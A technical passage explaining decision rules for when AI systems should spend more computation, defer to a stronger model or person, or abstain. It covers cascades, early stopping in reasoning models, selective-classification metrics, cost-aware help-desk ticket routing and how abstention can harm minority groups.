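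The labels also reflect cost only loosely. A model that gets a maths question right on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of at least one success in five, so the question will usually be labelled solvable even though a single attempt will probably fail. The reward treats an unnecessary delegation and a failed attempt as equally bad, whatever the stronger system charges. The labels don't reflect the stronger system's errors, so the model learns to delegate questions that that system can't answer either.

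## Deciding when to spend more computation

A system can often work longer on a doubtful case instead of handing it to someone else, by drawing more samples, extending its reasoning or running a larger model. The value of computation is the expected reduction in decision cost from this extra work, before subtracting the cost of the work itself. The system should continue only if the value exceeds that cost.

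Suppose again that a right answer costs 0, passing the case on costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 5, so the system answers if its chance of being right is at least 0.80. If the chance is 0.70, answering would cost 1.5 on average, so the system would pass the case on at a cost of 1. Suppose a further step of computation would raise the chance to 0.95 with probability 0.6, or lower it to 0.325 with probability 0.4. The system would answer after the good result, at an expected cost of 0.25, and pass the case on after the bad one. The average cost after the step would be 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.55, which is 0.45 less than passing the case on now, so the step is worth taking if it costs less than 0.45.

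A different step would move the chance to 0.75 or 0.65. Both are below 0.80, so the system would pass the case on either way. This step therefore has no value, even if it takes almost no computation.

### Where the effort pays

The table gives the value of two hypothetical checks on a yes-or-no question. The strong check is correct 90% of the time and the weak check 70% of the time, whether the true answer is yes or no.

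| Chance of being right before the check | Expected cost without a check | Value of the strong check | Value of the weak check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.64 | 0.32 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |

Of the chances in the table, both checks are worth most at 0.80, where answering and passing the case on have the same expected cost. Uncertainty is greatest at 0.50, but the weak check is useless there because its result raises the chance of being right only to 0.70, which is still too low to justify answering. A system that spent the most computation on its least certain cases would therefore waste much of it.

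The value of further computation depends as much on the stakes as on the model's uncertainty. In the card-payment example, a check that always reveals whether a payment is fraudulent is worth $57 on the $2,000 payment with a 5% chance of fraud, but only $1.50 on a $10 payment with the same chance.

### Why looking one step ahead stops too soon

At a chance of 0.50, one more weak check has no value by itself, so a system that looks only one check ahead will pass the case on. If it ran two checks with independent errors, they would agree 58% of the time, and the answer they agreed on would be right about 84% of the time, which is enough to answer. Before counting the checks themselves, this lowers the average cost from 1 to 0.87. If each check costs 0.05, the pair adds 0.10 and saves 0.13.

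*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) calls the one-step rule myopic and proves that whenever it recommends computing, the best possible rule does too. The myopic rule may therefore stop too early but never too late. The paper also shows that stopping is optimal if the myopic rule would stop now and at every point the system could reach by computing further. The example fails this condition because the first check moves the chance to 0.70, where a second check is worth 0.13.

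### Wald's two boundaries

Abraham Wald worked on a version of this problem in the 1940s. His sequential probability ratio test chooses between two hypotheses by tracking the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the observations so far are under one hypothesis than under the other. As TU Berlin's *Wald's Sequential Probability Ratio Test (SPRT)* explains, the test takes another observation while the log-likelihood ratio lies between a lower and an upper boundary, and stops as soon as the ratio leaves that interval.

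With the weak check, each "yes" adds ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, to the total, and each "no" subtracts the same amount. To reach either boundary, one verdict must therefore lead the other by a set number. If each check adds 0.05 to the loss and the system starts at 0.50, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to continue until one verdict leads by four.

The answer is then right 96.7% of the time, after an average of about 9.3 checks. The checks cost 0.47 and the remaining errors 0.16, for a total of 0.63, compared with 1 for passing the case on immediately. A system that always ran 19 checks and took the majority verdict would make errors at the same rate, but its checks alone would cost 0.95. If each check cost 0.10, even the sequential test would not be worth starting.

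Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than this one, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof concerns two fully specified hypotheses. In the example, the system also has to know that the checks are 70% reliable and that their errors are independent. Repeated samples from one language model can easily violate independence, since the model may make the same mistake every time.

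### The value of computation and its regress

Hay and colleagues trace the general theory to the 1960s, when Matheson applied Howard's work on the value of information to computation, and I. J. Good independently proposed using the same idea to control search in chess. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed it in papers from 1988 to 1991 and used it in a program that played Othello.

*Learning to select computations* (2017) gives Russell and Wefald's definition of the value of a computation. It is the expected improvement in the decision if the system performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of the whole sequence. Under their rule, the system stops when no computation has a positive value. Because the definition includes later computations, the rule avoids the myopic mistake of judging a computation only by its immediate benefit.

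Hay and colleagues proved that the average number of computations under the best rule can't exceed the value of perfect information divided by the penalty for one computation. In the weak-check example, perfect information is worth 1, so the average can't exceed 20 checks. A single case can still take any number of checks, since the verdicts can keep cancelling out.

They also showed that the best computation to run first can depend on an option whose value is already known. Suppose one option is worth −1.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and another is worth 0.25 or 1.75, also with equal probability. Learning the true value of either subtracts 0.2 from the system's payoff. With only these two options, the system should investigate the first. If a third option is known to be worth 1, it should investigate the second one first. A bank that hires an analyst may therefore need to change which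 automatic check it runs first, as well as how often it runs one.

Estimating the value of a computation also takes computation, so one can ask whether the estimate is worth making. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with a person deciding how much to save for retirement. The first problem is to choose an amount, the second is to choose how to deliberate about it, and the third is to choose a way of making that second choice. Some theorists have tried to prove that the hierarchy converges to a limit, or that every level above some point leads to the same action. Thorstad objects that such long chains have little to do with the problems real decision-makers face. The effort needed to solve each successive level grows rapidly, and the benefits soon diminish.

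A developer can do most of this work in advance by measuring how much a check reduced losses on past cases and storing the result as a threshold, which the system can then apply with almost no computation. The threshold can still be a good policy even though it will sometimes be wrong for a particular case.

### Cascades

In a cascade, a cheap model handles each case first, and a deferral rule decides whether to accept its answer or pass the case to a more expensive model. The usual rule passes the case on when the first model's confidence is below a threshold. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) derives the best rule for when the true probabilities are known. The system should call the second model only if this is expected to reduce the error cost by more than the cost of the call. This is the earlier rule for deferring to a fallible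 person, with a model replacing the person. In the table, an error costs 5, a call to the large model costs 0.50, and nobody else can take the case.

| Question | Small model's chance of being right | Large model's chance | Fall in error cost | Call the large model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long calculation | 0.60 | 0.95 | 1.75 | yes |
| Obscure fact | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.25 | no |
| Tricky wording | 0.75 | 0.97 | 1.10 | yes |

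No threshold on the small model's confidence can produce these three decisions, because any threshold that sends the question with tricky wording to the large model also sends the one about an obscure fact. Perfectly calibrating the small model wouldn't help, because the missing information is about the large model.

Jitkrittum and colleagues proved that a confidence threshold is as good as the best rule if the first model's chance of being right ranks cases in the same order as its advantage over the second model. The two orders match, for example, if the second model is equally reliable on every case. A threshold can fail if the second model does well on only a few kinds of case, or if some labels are random, since no model can predict those. A change in the population can also make the first model's confidence misleading.

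As a remedy, they train a small additional model on labelled examples to predict how much better the large model will do than the small one. In one version, the training target is 1 if only the large model was right, −1 if only the small one was, and 0 otherwise. Comparing the two models' confidence on each new case would save no computation, because the system would have to run the large model every time.

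### Results for language-model cascades

Bouchard (2026), in *Is Escalation Worth It?*, built cascades from eight language models and tested them on five benchmarks with nine deferral scores. Two-model cascades were 2.1 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than the best single model available for the same budget. Allowing more than two models brought no improvement in 118 of 135 comparisons, and the largest improvement was 0.43 points.

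The study also contains a formula that shows how a good confidence score can make a poor deferral score. Let a₁ and a₂ be the accuracies of the small and large models. Let A₁ be the probability that the score ranks a random question the small model gets right above a random one it gets wrong, and let A₂ be the same probability for the large model's answers. The gain in accuracy over passing on questions at random, averaged over all deferral rates, is

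$$a_1(1-a_1)\left(A_1-\tfrac12\right) - a_2(1-a_2)\left(A_2-\tfrac12\right)$$

Suppose the small and large models are 60% and 80% accurate and A₁ is 0.8. If the score has no relation to the large model's errors, A₂ is 0.5 and the gain is 7.2 percentage points. If the score mainly reflects how hard a question is for any model, A₂ might also be 0.8, and the gain falls to 2.4 points.

Bouchard tested this explanation with simulated scores. When a score was very good (A₁ = 0.9) and reflected only the current model's correctness, a third model helped on four of the five benchmarks. When equally good scores also reflected shared difficulty, these gains did not persist.

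Training the score on the difference between the models, rather than on the current model's correctness, also usually helped. For scores computed from the text of the question and answer, this change raised the gain from two-model cascades on four of the five benchmarks. On coding problems, the gain rose from 4.7 to 7.3 points. On two benchmarks, though, the best score was an untrained measure of how concentrated the model's token probabilities were.

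Bouchard also describes two related papers from 2025. Dekoninck and colleagues derived the best way to combine cascades with routing, given estimates of each model's quality. In routing, the system picks a model before any has answered. Valkanas and colleagues optimized longer cascades under probabilistic limits on cost.

Several other studies found that cascades fail when the first model's confidence is uninformative. In *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026), right and wrong answers had the same near-zero average token entropy, so no threshold could separate them. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) tested cascades for educational assessment. A cascade using Claude Haiku, whose confidence was informative, matched the accuracy of its large model at close to the small model's cost. One using Gemini Lite, whose confidence hardly varied, saved money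 but never matched its large model's accuracy.

A model can also be accurate without being a good first stage. *System Switch* (2026) paired fast decision models with a slower reasoning model. For the two most accurate fast models that had not been trained on the task, deferring by confidence was no better than deferring at random. Training another fast model on the task did not make it more accurate, but its confidence was a good guide to which of its decisions were wrong. It reached 82% accuracy when it deferred half of its decisions. The best of the trained fast models never gained from deferring to a weaker reasoner, even though deferring by confidence was better than deferring at random.

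Deferring more cases does not always improve results, even when cost is ignored. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026), cascades for three types of hallucination did best when the first model deferred 20% to 30% of cases. For another type, deferral made results worse at every rate tested.

The extra computation can also come from the same model. In *When Should LLMs Abstain?*, Şenol (2026) had models list the information a question requires, rate their confidence in each item, and answer only if the average rating was high enough. This takes three calls instead of one. Across eleven models, wrong answers fell from 13.1% to 8.9% of questions, and the models abstained on 12.3%. If a correct answer costs 0, an abstention 1 and a wrong answer 5, the average cost per question falls from about 0.66 to 0.57, so the two extra calls together are worth at most about 0.09.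 Some of that gain may come from allowing the models to abstain, since the one-call version had to answer everything. Şenol also counted about 69% of the abstentions as lost value.

### Stopping in the middle of reasoning

A language model that reasons at length before answering can be stopped at many points. Abstaining before the reasoning starts saves the most computation, but the question alone may not show where the reasoning will go wrong. Waiting to judge the finished answer makes all the evidence available but saves no computation. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) studied a rule that can abstain at any token.

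They treat abstention as an additional action, available alongside the ordinary tokens. A right final answer earns a reward of 1, a wrong one earns 0, and abstaining earns a fixed reward r⊥ between 0 and 1. The value of an unfinished response is then the probability that its final answer will be right, given the question and the text so far:

$$V_t = P(\text{final answer right}\mid x,\, y_{1:t})$$

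The model abstains as soon as its chance of success falls below the abstention reward, r⊥. If a correct answer costs 0, an abstention 1 and an error 5, r⊥ is 0.8, so the model would stop once that chance was below 80%.

Assuming that the system knows the value exactly, Davidov and colleagues proved several results about the expected reward:

- The rule does at least as well as never abstaining, and at least as well as always abstaining. It is strictly better than never abstaining if the value can fall below r⊥ at some point.
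- It does at least as well as applying the same threshold to the question alone.
- It does at least as well as applying the threshold once at a later fixed position, provided that a response whose value has fallen below r⊥ can't be back above it at that position. Otherwise the fixed rule may win, by at most a quantity the paper calls the expected recovery surplus.
- It is the best of all rules that can abstain if the underlying model already earns the highest possible reward among models that never abstain.

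The last result is weaker than it sounds. The proof shows that such a model's chance of success stays the same from the question to the end of the answer, so watching the reasoning would not improve a decision made at the start.

Another theorem limits the gain over never abstaining. Suppose the reward for abstaining, r⊥, is 0.8, the system abstains on 10% of questions immediately and on 40% during the reasoning, and no single token changes the chance of success by more than 0.05. The gain is then at most 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.10. Abstentions during the reasoning add little because the rule stops as soon as the chance of success falls below r⊥, when abstaining and continuing are worth almost the same.

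### What the rule leaves out

The reward has no penalty for using tokens. If waiting has no penalty either, the system loses nothing by letting the model finish reasoning and abstaining just before it commits to an answer. The only reason to stop earlier is to save computation.

In the first example in this section, the chance of success is 0.70, and the next step of reasoning will move it to 0.95 with probability 0.6 or to 0.325 otherwise. With r⊥ at 0.8, the rule abstains and earns 0.80. A system that took the next step and abstained only after the bad result would earn 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89. The rule misses this gain because it compares abstaining now with finishing the answer whatever happens, and leaves out the option of abstaining later. It can therefore cut off reasoning that would have recovered, and in this respect it is even more prone to stopping early than the myopic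 rule.

The same example contradicts one claim in the paper. Davidov and colleagues show that the best rule abstains only if continuing is worth less than r⊥, and they report that their own rule meets this condition. In the example, continuing is worth 0.89. Their proof sets the value after the next token to zero because the system has abstained, but it should use the value of having continued. The comparisons with never abstaining and with fixed positions don't depend on this step.

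The fix is to subtract a penalty for each token and include the value of being able to abstain later. In the example, the next step of reasoning is worth 0.09 on the reward scale, or 0.45 on the original cost scale, so the model should continue if the penalty for that step is smaller. Davidov and colleagues suggest a different extension that makes the abstention reward depend on how far the model has got, because a nearly solved problem may be worth finishing even at moderate confidence.

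### The probe and its results

The true value is unknown, so the researchers estimate it with a probe, a small two-layer network that reads the language model's internal state at each token. To train it, they generate complete answers and label every token in an answer 1 if the answer is right or 0 if it is wrong. With enough data and a flexible enough probe, the probe learns the probability that the finished answer will be right. The intermediate steps don't need to be judged separately, which is an advantage because a model can correct an early mistake or spoil a good start.

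They tested the rule with Phi-3-mini and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 maths model, both old and small by current standards. The table gives accuracy on the questions the system answered when it abstained on 90% of OlympiadBench, a set of competition-level maths problems. The two middle columns give the best result from three methods at each position.

| Model | Accuracy with no abstention | Best method using the question alone | Best method after 100 tokens | Rule applied at every token |
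|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 | 16% | 34% | 33% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 | 43% | 69% | 75% | 91% |

These are large improvements in ranking, but a 90% abstention rate is high. Out of 1,000 questions, Phi-3 would answer 100 and get 64 right, whereas it would get about 160 right if it answered all 1,000. With a reward of 0.8 for abstaining, its average reward would be 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.784, slightly less than the 0.8 it would get by never answering. Qwen2.5 would get 0.811. Whether the rule is useful at this abstention rate therefore depends on the model as well as the reward for abstaining.

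On GSM8K, school maths problems that both models usually get right, accuracy on the questions answered was 92% at 10% abstention and 99% at 90%. The rule saved 63% to 86% of the tokens that a probe reading only the question saved at 10% abstention, and 92% to 95% at 90%. Probes trained on one of the two datasets also worked well on the other.

Davidov and colleagues did not compare the rule with abstaining after the answer was complete. A developer needs that comparison to judge whether the tokens saved by stopping early justify the loss in accuracy.

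### Stopping when the text shows doubt

Reasoning models often continue at length on questions that can't be answered because information is missing. In *Statistical Early Stopping for Reasoning Models*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) look for phrases such as "impossible to determine" in the reasoning. They compiled a list of 102 such phrases from responses to school maths problems, half of which had missing information. Because the method uses only the text, it works with models whose internal states are hidden.

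Their first rule treats the phrases as arrivals in a renewal process, a standard model of events separated by random gaps. If the gaps have mean μ and standard deviation σ on answerable questions, and N_t phrases have appeared after t tokens, the rule computes

$$Z_t = \frac{N_t - t/\mu}{\sqrt{t\sigma^2/\mu^3}}$$

Suppose μ and σ are both 500 tokens. After 2,000 tokens, the expected number of phrases is 4, with a standard deviation of 2, so 10 phrases give a Z of 3. With up to 20 checks and a 5% limit on false stops, the threshold is about 2.8. Z exceeds it, so the system stops. The researchers regard this as an approximation, because the gaps in real text aren't independent.

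The second rule, Maxwise, is a conformal method. At regular checkpoints, it divides the number of phrases by the number of tokens to get a density. It records the highest density in each answerable example and sets the threshold near the top of these maxima. With 199 examples and a 5% limit, the threshold is the 190th lowest maximum. If the new question is exchangeable with the examples, the chance of wrongly stopping on an answerable question is at most 5%, however many checkpoints there are.

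Xie and colleagues set their thresholds on GSM8K and tested twelve reasoning models on four sets of maths questions, only the first of which resembled GSM8K. Each cell gives the share of answerable questions on which the system wrongly stopped, followed by the share of unanswerable questions on which it correctly stopped.

| Stopping rule | GSM-MC | UMWP | MiP | MMLU maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
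| Length of the reasoning | 4.5% / 32% | 0.6% / 9% | 20.7% / 62% | 12.9% / 40% |
| Entropy of possible answers | 4.8% / 45% | 1.3% / 15% | 19.4% / 55% | 2.6% / 15% |
| Renewal rule | 3.8% / 70% | 2.9% / 47% | 1.1% / 71% | 0.8% / 66% |
| Maxwise rule | 5.4% / 71% | 5.5% / 49% | 3.2% / 73% | 2.6% / 75% |

The two phrase-based rules saved between 38% and 70% of the tokens spent on unanswerable questions. They did worst on UMWP because many responses there ended before the first checkpoint at 250 tokens. They also can't detect a problem that the response never mentions.

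The same study found that a linear probe of the model's internal state was much less reliable on unfamiliar questions. With two 14-billion-parameter models, the probe wrongly stopped on 31% to 41% of the answerable questions in MiP and MMLU, while the phrase-based rules wrongly stopped on at most about 6%. Davidov and colleagues, by contrast, reported that their probe transferred well, but it predicted whether an answer would be right, and they tested transfer only between two sets of answerable maths problems. A developer who relies on a probe should measure how often it wrongly stops on the kind of questions users will ask.

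Neither phrase-based rule accounts for how common unanswerable questions are. With Maxwise's error rates on MMLU, if 5% of questions are unanswerable, the system will rightly stop on about 38 out of every 1,000 questions and wrongly stop on about 25. If only 1% are unanswerable, it will rightly stop on about 8 and wrongly stop on about 26, so letting the model finish may be better.

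## Testing an abstention rule before and after deployment

A threshold can do well partly by luck on the cases a team used to choose it, so a fair test needs labelled cases that the team did not use to make any earlier choice.

### The test procedure

1. Divide the labelled cases into separate sets for training, calibration and testing. Keep near-identical cases in the same set. If the system will handle future cases, take the test cases from a later period than the rest.
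2. Write down the costs of a right answer, a wrong answer and an abstention.
3. Use the calibration set to choose the threshold, recalibrating the scores first if necessary.
4. Fix the threshold, then run the system once on the test set.
5. Report the average cost, the coverage and the selective risk, along with the cost of always answering and the cost of always abstaining.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with other plausible costs.

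Selective risk means little without coverage, because a system can have a 1% error rate by answering only one case in fifty. If right answers cost nothing, the three figures in step 5 are related by

$$\text{average cost} = (1-\text{coverage})\,c_{\text{abstain}} + \text{coverage}\times\text{selective risk}\times c_{\text{error}}$$

A reader with different costs can therefore calculate the average cost of using the same threshold. Comparing that threshold with always abstaining also matters, as Phi-3's results on competition maths showed.

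*ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026), for example, keeps the data for each step strictly separate. Gogulapati trained an image classifier on 45,000 photographs and used another 2,000 to decide which saved version of the network to keep. He used two sets of 1,000 to build the confidence scores, a further 1,000 to choose thresholds, and 10,000 for the final test. Before looking at any calibration labels, he fixed a list of 315 candidate rules.

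With a 5% error limit, one of the scores accepted 84.8% of the test images, with an error rate of 2.05% on those images. This was well below the limit because Gogulapati chose the threshold using a cautious upper bound on the error rate that had to hold for all 315 rules at once. A test report should give the limit, the bound and the observed rate. When no rule met the limit, Gogulapati recorded the error rate as undefined instead of zero, because a system that answers nothing has no error rate.

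### What the area under the curve rewards

Researchers who compare abstention methods often want one number for the whole risk-coverage curve. The usual choice is the area under it, or AURC, which is the average selective risk over all coverage levels. Lower is better. (The average gap to a perfect ranking that Rabanser and Papernot measured is this area minus the area for a perfect ranking.)

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) proposed a revised measure called AUGRC in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. AUGRC measures wrong answers at each coverage level as a share of all cases, including those on which the system abstains, and averages that share over all coverage levels.

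AURC and AUGRC weight confident errors differently. If u is the share of cases with higher confidence than an error, the error has a weight of −ln u in AURC and 1 − u in AUGRC. *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (2025) gives an equivalent formula for AURC.

| Share of cases ranked above the error | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 2.30 | 0.90 |
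| 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.10 |

Under AURC, an error near the top of the ranking counts more than six times as much as one in the middle, but under AUGRC it counts only twice as much. This can give the worse system a better AURC. Traub and colleagues found an example on CIFAR-10, where one system had a better AURC than another that had both higher accuracy and a better ranking. The more accurate system made 446 errors, but four of them were among the 27% of images on which it was most confident, and these four had a large effect on its AURC. Both systems' most confident errors were on images that were ambiguous or wrongly labelled, so AURC may partly measure mistakes in the labels.

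AUGRC can't go wrong in this way. It depends only on the accuracy a and on A, the probability that the score ranks a random right answer above a random wrong one:

$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-A) + \tfrac12(1-a)^2$$

Raising either a or A lowers AUGRC. On five of six datasets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed which three of 13 methods ranked highest. When two scores belong to the same classifier, however, a is the same for both, so AUGRC always ranks them in the same order as A. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) points out that AUGRC can't serve as an independent check in that case.

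### Two systems that cost and area rank differently

Neither area accounts for the cost of an abstention. Suppose two systems each make 200 errors on the same 1,000 cases. The table divides the cases by confidence, and within each row the score doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones.

| Cases, in order of confidence | Errors by system A | Errors by system B |
|---|---|---|
| First 400 | 0 | 36 |
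| Next 400 | 96 | 36 |
| Last 200 | 104 | 128 |

If a right answer has a loss of 0, an abstention 1 and an error 5, answering has a lower expected loss than abstaining only where the error rate is below 20%. System A should therefore answer the first 400 cases and abstain on the other 600. System B should answer the first 800, of which it gets 72 wrong.

| Measure (lower is better) | System A | System B |
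|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.062 | 0.102 |
| AUGRC | 0.049 | 0.056 |
| Average cost if an error costs 5 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Average cost if an error costs 10 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

System A scores better on both areas, but system B has the lower cost whenever an error costs between about 1.6 and 5.6 times as much as an abstention. The areas average over every coverage level, including those that nobody would choose at these costs. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a similar conflict. A policy has a good area and is best at 50% to 70% coverage, but it is worse at the 80% coverage where people would use it.

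The area under a performance curve is a reasonable summary for a developer who doesn't know how others will use a method, but a team that knows roughly what its errors cost should compare average costs at the thresholds it would use.

The usual versions of both areas also treat all errors as equally serious. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives each of 15,000 questions its own error cost, estimated by asking language models to pick the most and least consequential question from sets of four. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 62% for Gemini 3.6 Flash, but Gemini scored higher on the paper's measure, 0.82 to 0.73. Half of the questions had no proper answer, and Gemini declined 92% of those, compared with 62% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The measure still averages over all coverage levels, so it can also disagree with the cost at a particular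 threshold.

### A complete test: routing support tickets

Gupta (2026) followed nearly all of this procedure in *Cost-Aware Abstention for LLM-Based IT Ticket Classification*. The data were 47,837 requests to an IT help desk, each in one of eight categories. Gupta assigned a cost of 0 to automatically routing a ticket correctly, 1 to sending it to a person, and 5 to misrouting it.

The main classifier was a logistic regression that used the words and word pairs in each ticket. Gupta trained it on 33,486 tickets, compared five thresholds on another 4,784, and tested it on the remaining 9,567.

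| Policy | Cost on calibration tickets | Cost on test tickets | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Route every ticket | – | 0.763 | 100% | 15.3% |
| Threshold 0.50 | 0.493 | 0.510 | 81.0% | 7.9% |
| Threshold 0.60 | 0.461 | 0.472 | 70.5% | 5.0% |
| Threshold 0.70 | 0.477 | 0.494 | 60.1% | 3.2% |
| Threshold 0.80 | 0.537 | 0.556 | 48.7% | 1.8% |
| Threshold 0.90 | 0.654 | 0.673 | 33.7% | 0.6% |
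| Send every ticket to a person | – | 1.000 | 0% | – |

The threshold chosen on the calibration tickets was 0.60. On the test tickets, it lowered the average cost from 0.763 to 0.472, a fall of 38% (95% interval: 36% to 40%). Misroutings fell from 15.3% to 3.5% of all tickets. At all five thresholds, the average cost was slightly higher on the test tickets than on the calibration tickets, so the test tickets were probably a little harder.

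At these costs, the break-even probability is 0.80, but the best threshold was 0.60. Subtracting neighbouring rows of the table shows why, because it gives the number of extra tickets accepted at each lower threshold and how many of them the classifier got right.

| Raw confidence score | Share of tickets routed correctly |
|---|---|
| 0.50 to 0.60 | 73% |
| 0.60 to 0.70 | 85% |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | 91% |
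| 0.80 to 0.90 | 96% |

The classifier was underconfident. Its chance of being right passed 80% at a raw score of about 0.60, so the break-even threshold for its raw scores is about 0.60. Setting the threshold at 0.80 would have sent another 22% of tickets to people, although the classifier routed 88% of those correctly.

A raw threshold that works for one model may not work for another. DistilBERT, a small language model that Gupta trained on the same tickets, did best at 0.90, the highest threshold tested. Its average cost was 0.396, lower than the logistic regression's.

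### A confidence score that never changes

Gupta also asked four general-purpose language models to classify 1,000 of the test tickets and state their confidence. Each model did this once with no examples and once with three examples of each category.

With examples, GPT-4o-mini gave every ticket a confidence of 1.000 but got 45.9% of them right. Trusting those scores would mean routing every ticket, at an average cost of 0.541 × 5, or about 2.70. Recalibration changed every score to 0.48, close to the actual accuracy. That was below the 0.80 threshold, so the system then sent every ticket to a person, at a cost of 1 per ticket.

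Recalibration therefore prevented a serious mistake, but it couldn't separate the model's right answers from its wrong ones, because all the answers had the same score. The share of the eight combinations of model and prompt that chose the same category separated them somewhat better, but computing it requires running all eight.

After recalibration, seven of the eight combinations sent every ticket to a person. The eighth, Claude Haiku 4.5 with examples, routed 19 of the 1,000 tickets, all correctly, which lowered the average cost from 1 to 0.981. With so few tickets, its true accuracy on such cases could be as low as 82%.

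### Sixteen combinations of costs

To see whether the result depended on the chosen costs, Gupta repeated the analysis of the logistic regression with four costs for human triage and four for a misrouting. For each pair, Gupta chose the policy using the calibration tickets, then compared it on the test tickets with the cheaper of the two trivial policies. The table gives six of the results.

| Triage cost ÷ misrouting cost | Break-even probability | Raw threshold chosen | Saving |
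|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.975 | 0.88 | 25% |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.71 | 41% |
| 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 47% |
| 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 37% |
| 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 8.5% |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.2% |

The chosen policy had a lower cost than both trivial policies in 14 of the 16 settings. In one of the other two, triage cost as much as a misrouting, so abstaining could never reduce the cost and the chosen policy was to route everything. In the other, shown in the last row of the table, the threshold cost slightly more than routing everything. Several of the pairs have the same cost ratio, so the 16 settings amount to 12 different tests.

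The saving is largest near a ratio of 0.15 because the classifier misroutes 15.3% of tickets. At that ratio, letting the classifier route every ticket costs about the same as sending every ticket to people, and neither is a good policy. If triage costs very little or nearly as much as an error, one of these two policies is close to the best available.

With the original costs, a search in steps of 0.01 gave a threshold of 0.65, which saved 36.9% on the test tickets. The original threshold, chosen from only five options, saved 38.1%. A finer search can fit the calibration tickets more closely without doing better on new ones.

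### What the ticket study leaves open

The costs are illustrative, and a company would have to estimate its own. Gupta also assumed that people never misroute the tickets they receive. If they misrouted about 20% of those tickets and the threshold stayed at 0.60, the whole saving would disappear.

The comparison between trained classifiers and language models was uneven. The classifiers learned from 33,486 labelled tickets, while the language models were given only the category names and at most 24 examples, with no definitions to separate "Miscellaneous" from "Internal Project". The language models were also small or old by the standards of late 2026. The study shows that these models were unsafe to use with these prompts, but it provides little evidence of what a current model could do with a proper description of the categories.

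All the tickets came from one public dataset, which Gupta divided at random, so the test can't show how well the rule would work over time. About 7% of the test tickets had a near copy in the training set. These copies made little difference to accuracy, which was 84.7% with the original split and 85.0% when Gupta kept near copies on the same side of the split.

### When the average improves and a group loses

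A test that reports only averages can miss serious harm. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, studied five datasets in which a misleading clue usually accompanies the right label. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task is to identify blond hair, and most of the blond people are women. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training photographs are of blond men. In a set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect fluid around the lung, and most patients with fluid also have a support device, such as the tube that drains it. Patients with fluid but no device matter most, because their doctors may not have noticed the fluid yet.

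The researchers trained each model in the usual way and then raised its confidence threshold step by step. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets. The results for the group with the lowest initial accuracy were much worse.

- On CelebA, its accuracy fell as the model abstained more.
- On the X-rays, a set of bird photographs and a set of online comments, its accuracy sometimes rose and sometimes fell.
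- On MultiNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, its accuracy rose from 65% to 75% as coverage fell from 100% to 50%. The next-worst group went from 77% to 95%.

If a model relies on a misleading clue, many of its errors on one group will be confident, and abstaining can then remove a larger share of that group's right answers than of its wrong ones. Suppose each prediction has a margin, equal to its confidence if right and minus its confidence if wrong. In this invented example, margins are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 1 for most people and −0.5 for a group that makes up 5% of cases.

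| | Accuracy with no abstention | Accuracy when the system abstains below a confidence of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 81% | 93% |
| The majority | 84% | 96% |
| The 5% group | 31% | 18% |

Jones and colleagues proved that, for a broad family of symmetric distributions that includes this one, abstention raises a group's accuracy if that accuracy starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below. Even a group that gains usually gains less than its share. On the worst group, the real systems were substantially less accurate than a hypothetical system that gave the same number of right and wrong answers overall but chose them without regard to group.

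It helped to make the model equally good for every group before adding abstention. The researchers used a training method that minimizes the loss of whichever group is doing worst. With these models, abstention raised accuracy for the worst groups too, though small shortfalls remained on two datasets. The method requires a group label for each training case, which many datasets lack.

To detect the problem after deployment, a team has to track coverage and selective risk separately for each group. This is difficult for small groups because the estimates are imprecise. Two errors in 40 answered cases is a rate of 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.6% to 17%. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, recommends statistical tests that adapt to group size, because comparing raw rates with a fixed limit causes false alarms in small groups and can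 miss real differences in large ones.

### When the inputs drift

In *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, Doku (2026) trained a film recommender on early ratings and tested it on later ones. The confidence score was based on how many ratings the system had already seen for the user and the film. Abstaining on the least confident 10% of predictions lowered the typical error from 1.027 to 1.021 stars. Abstaining on the least confident 25% gave an error of 1.035 stars, higher than with no abstention.

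The number of past ratings measures how much data the system has on someone's old tastes, but not whether those tastes have changed. A score based on disagreement among five models worked much better. With that score, abstaining on 25% of predictions lowered the error from 1.024 to 1.001.

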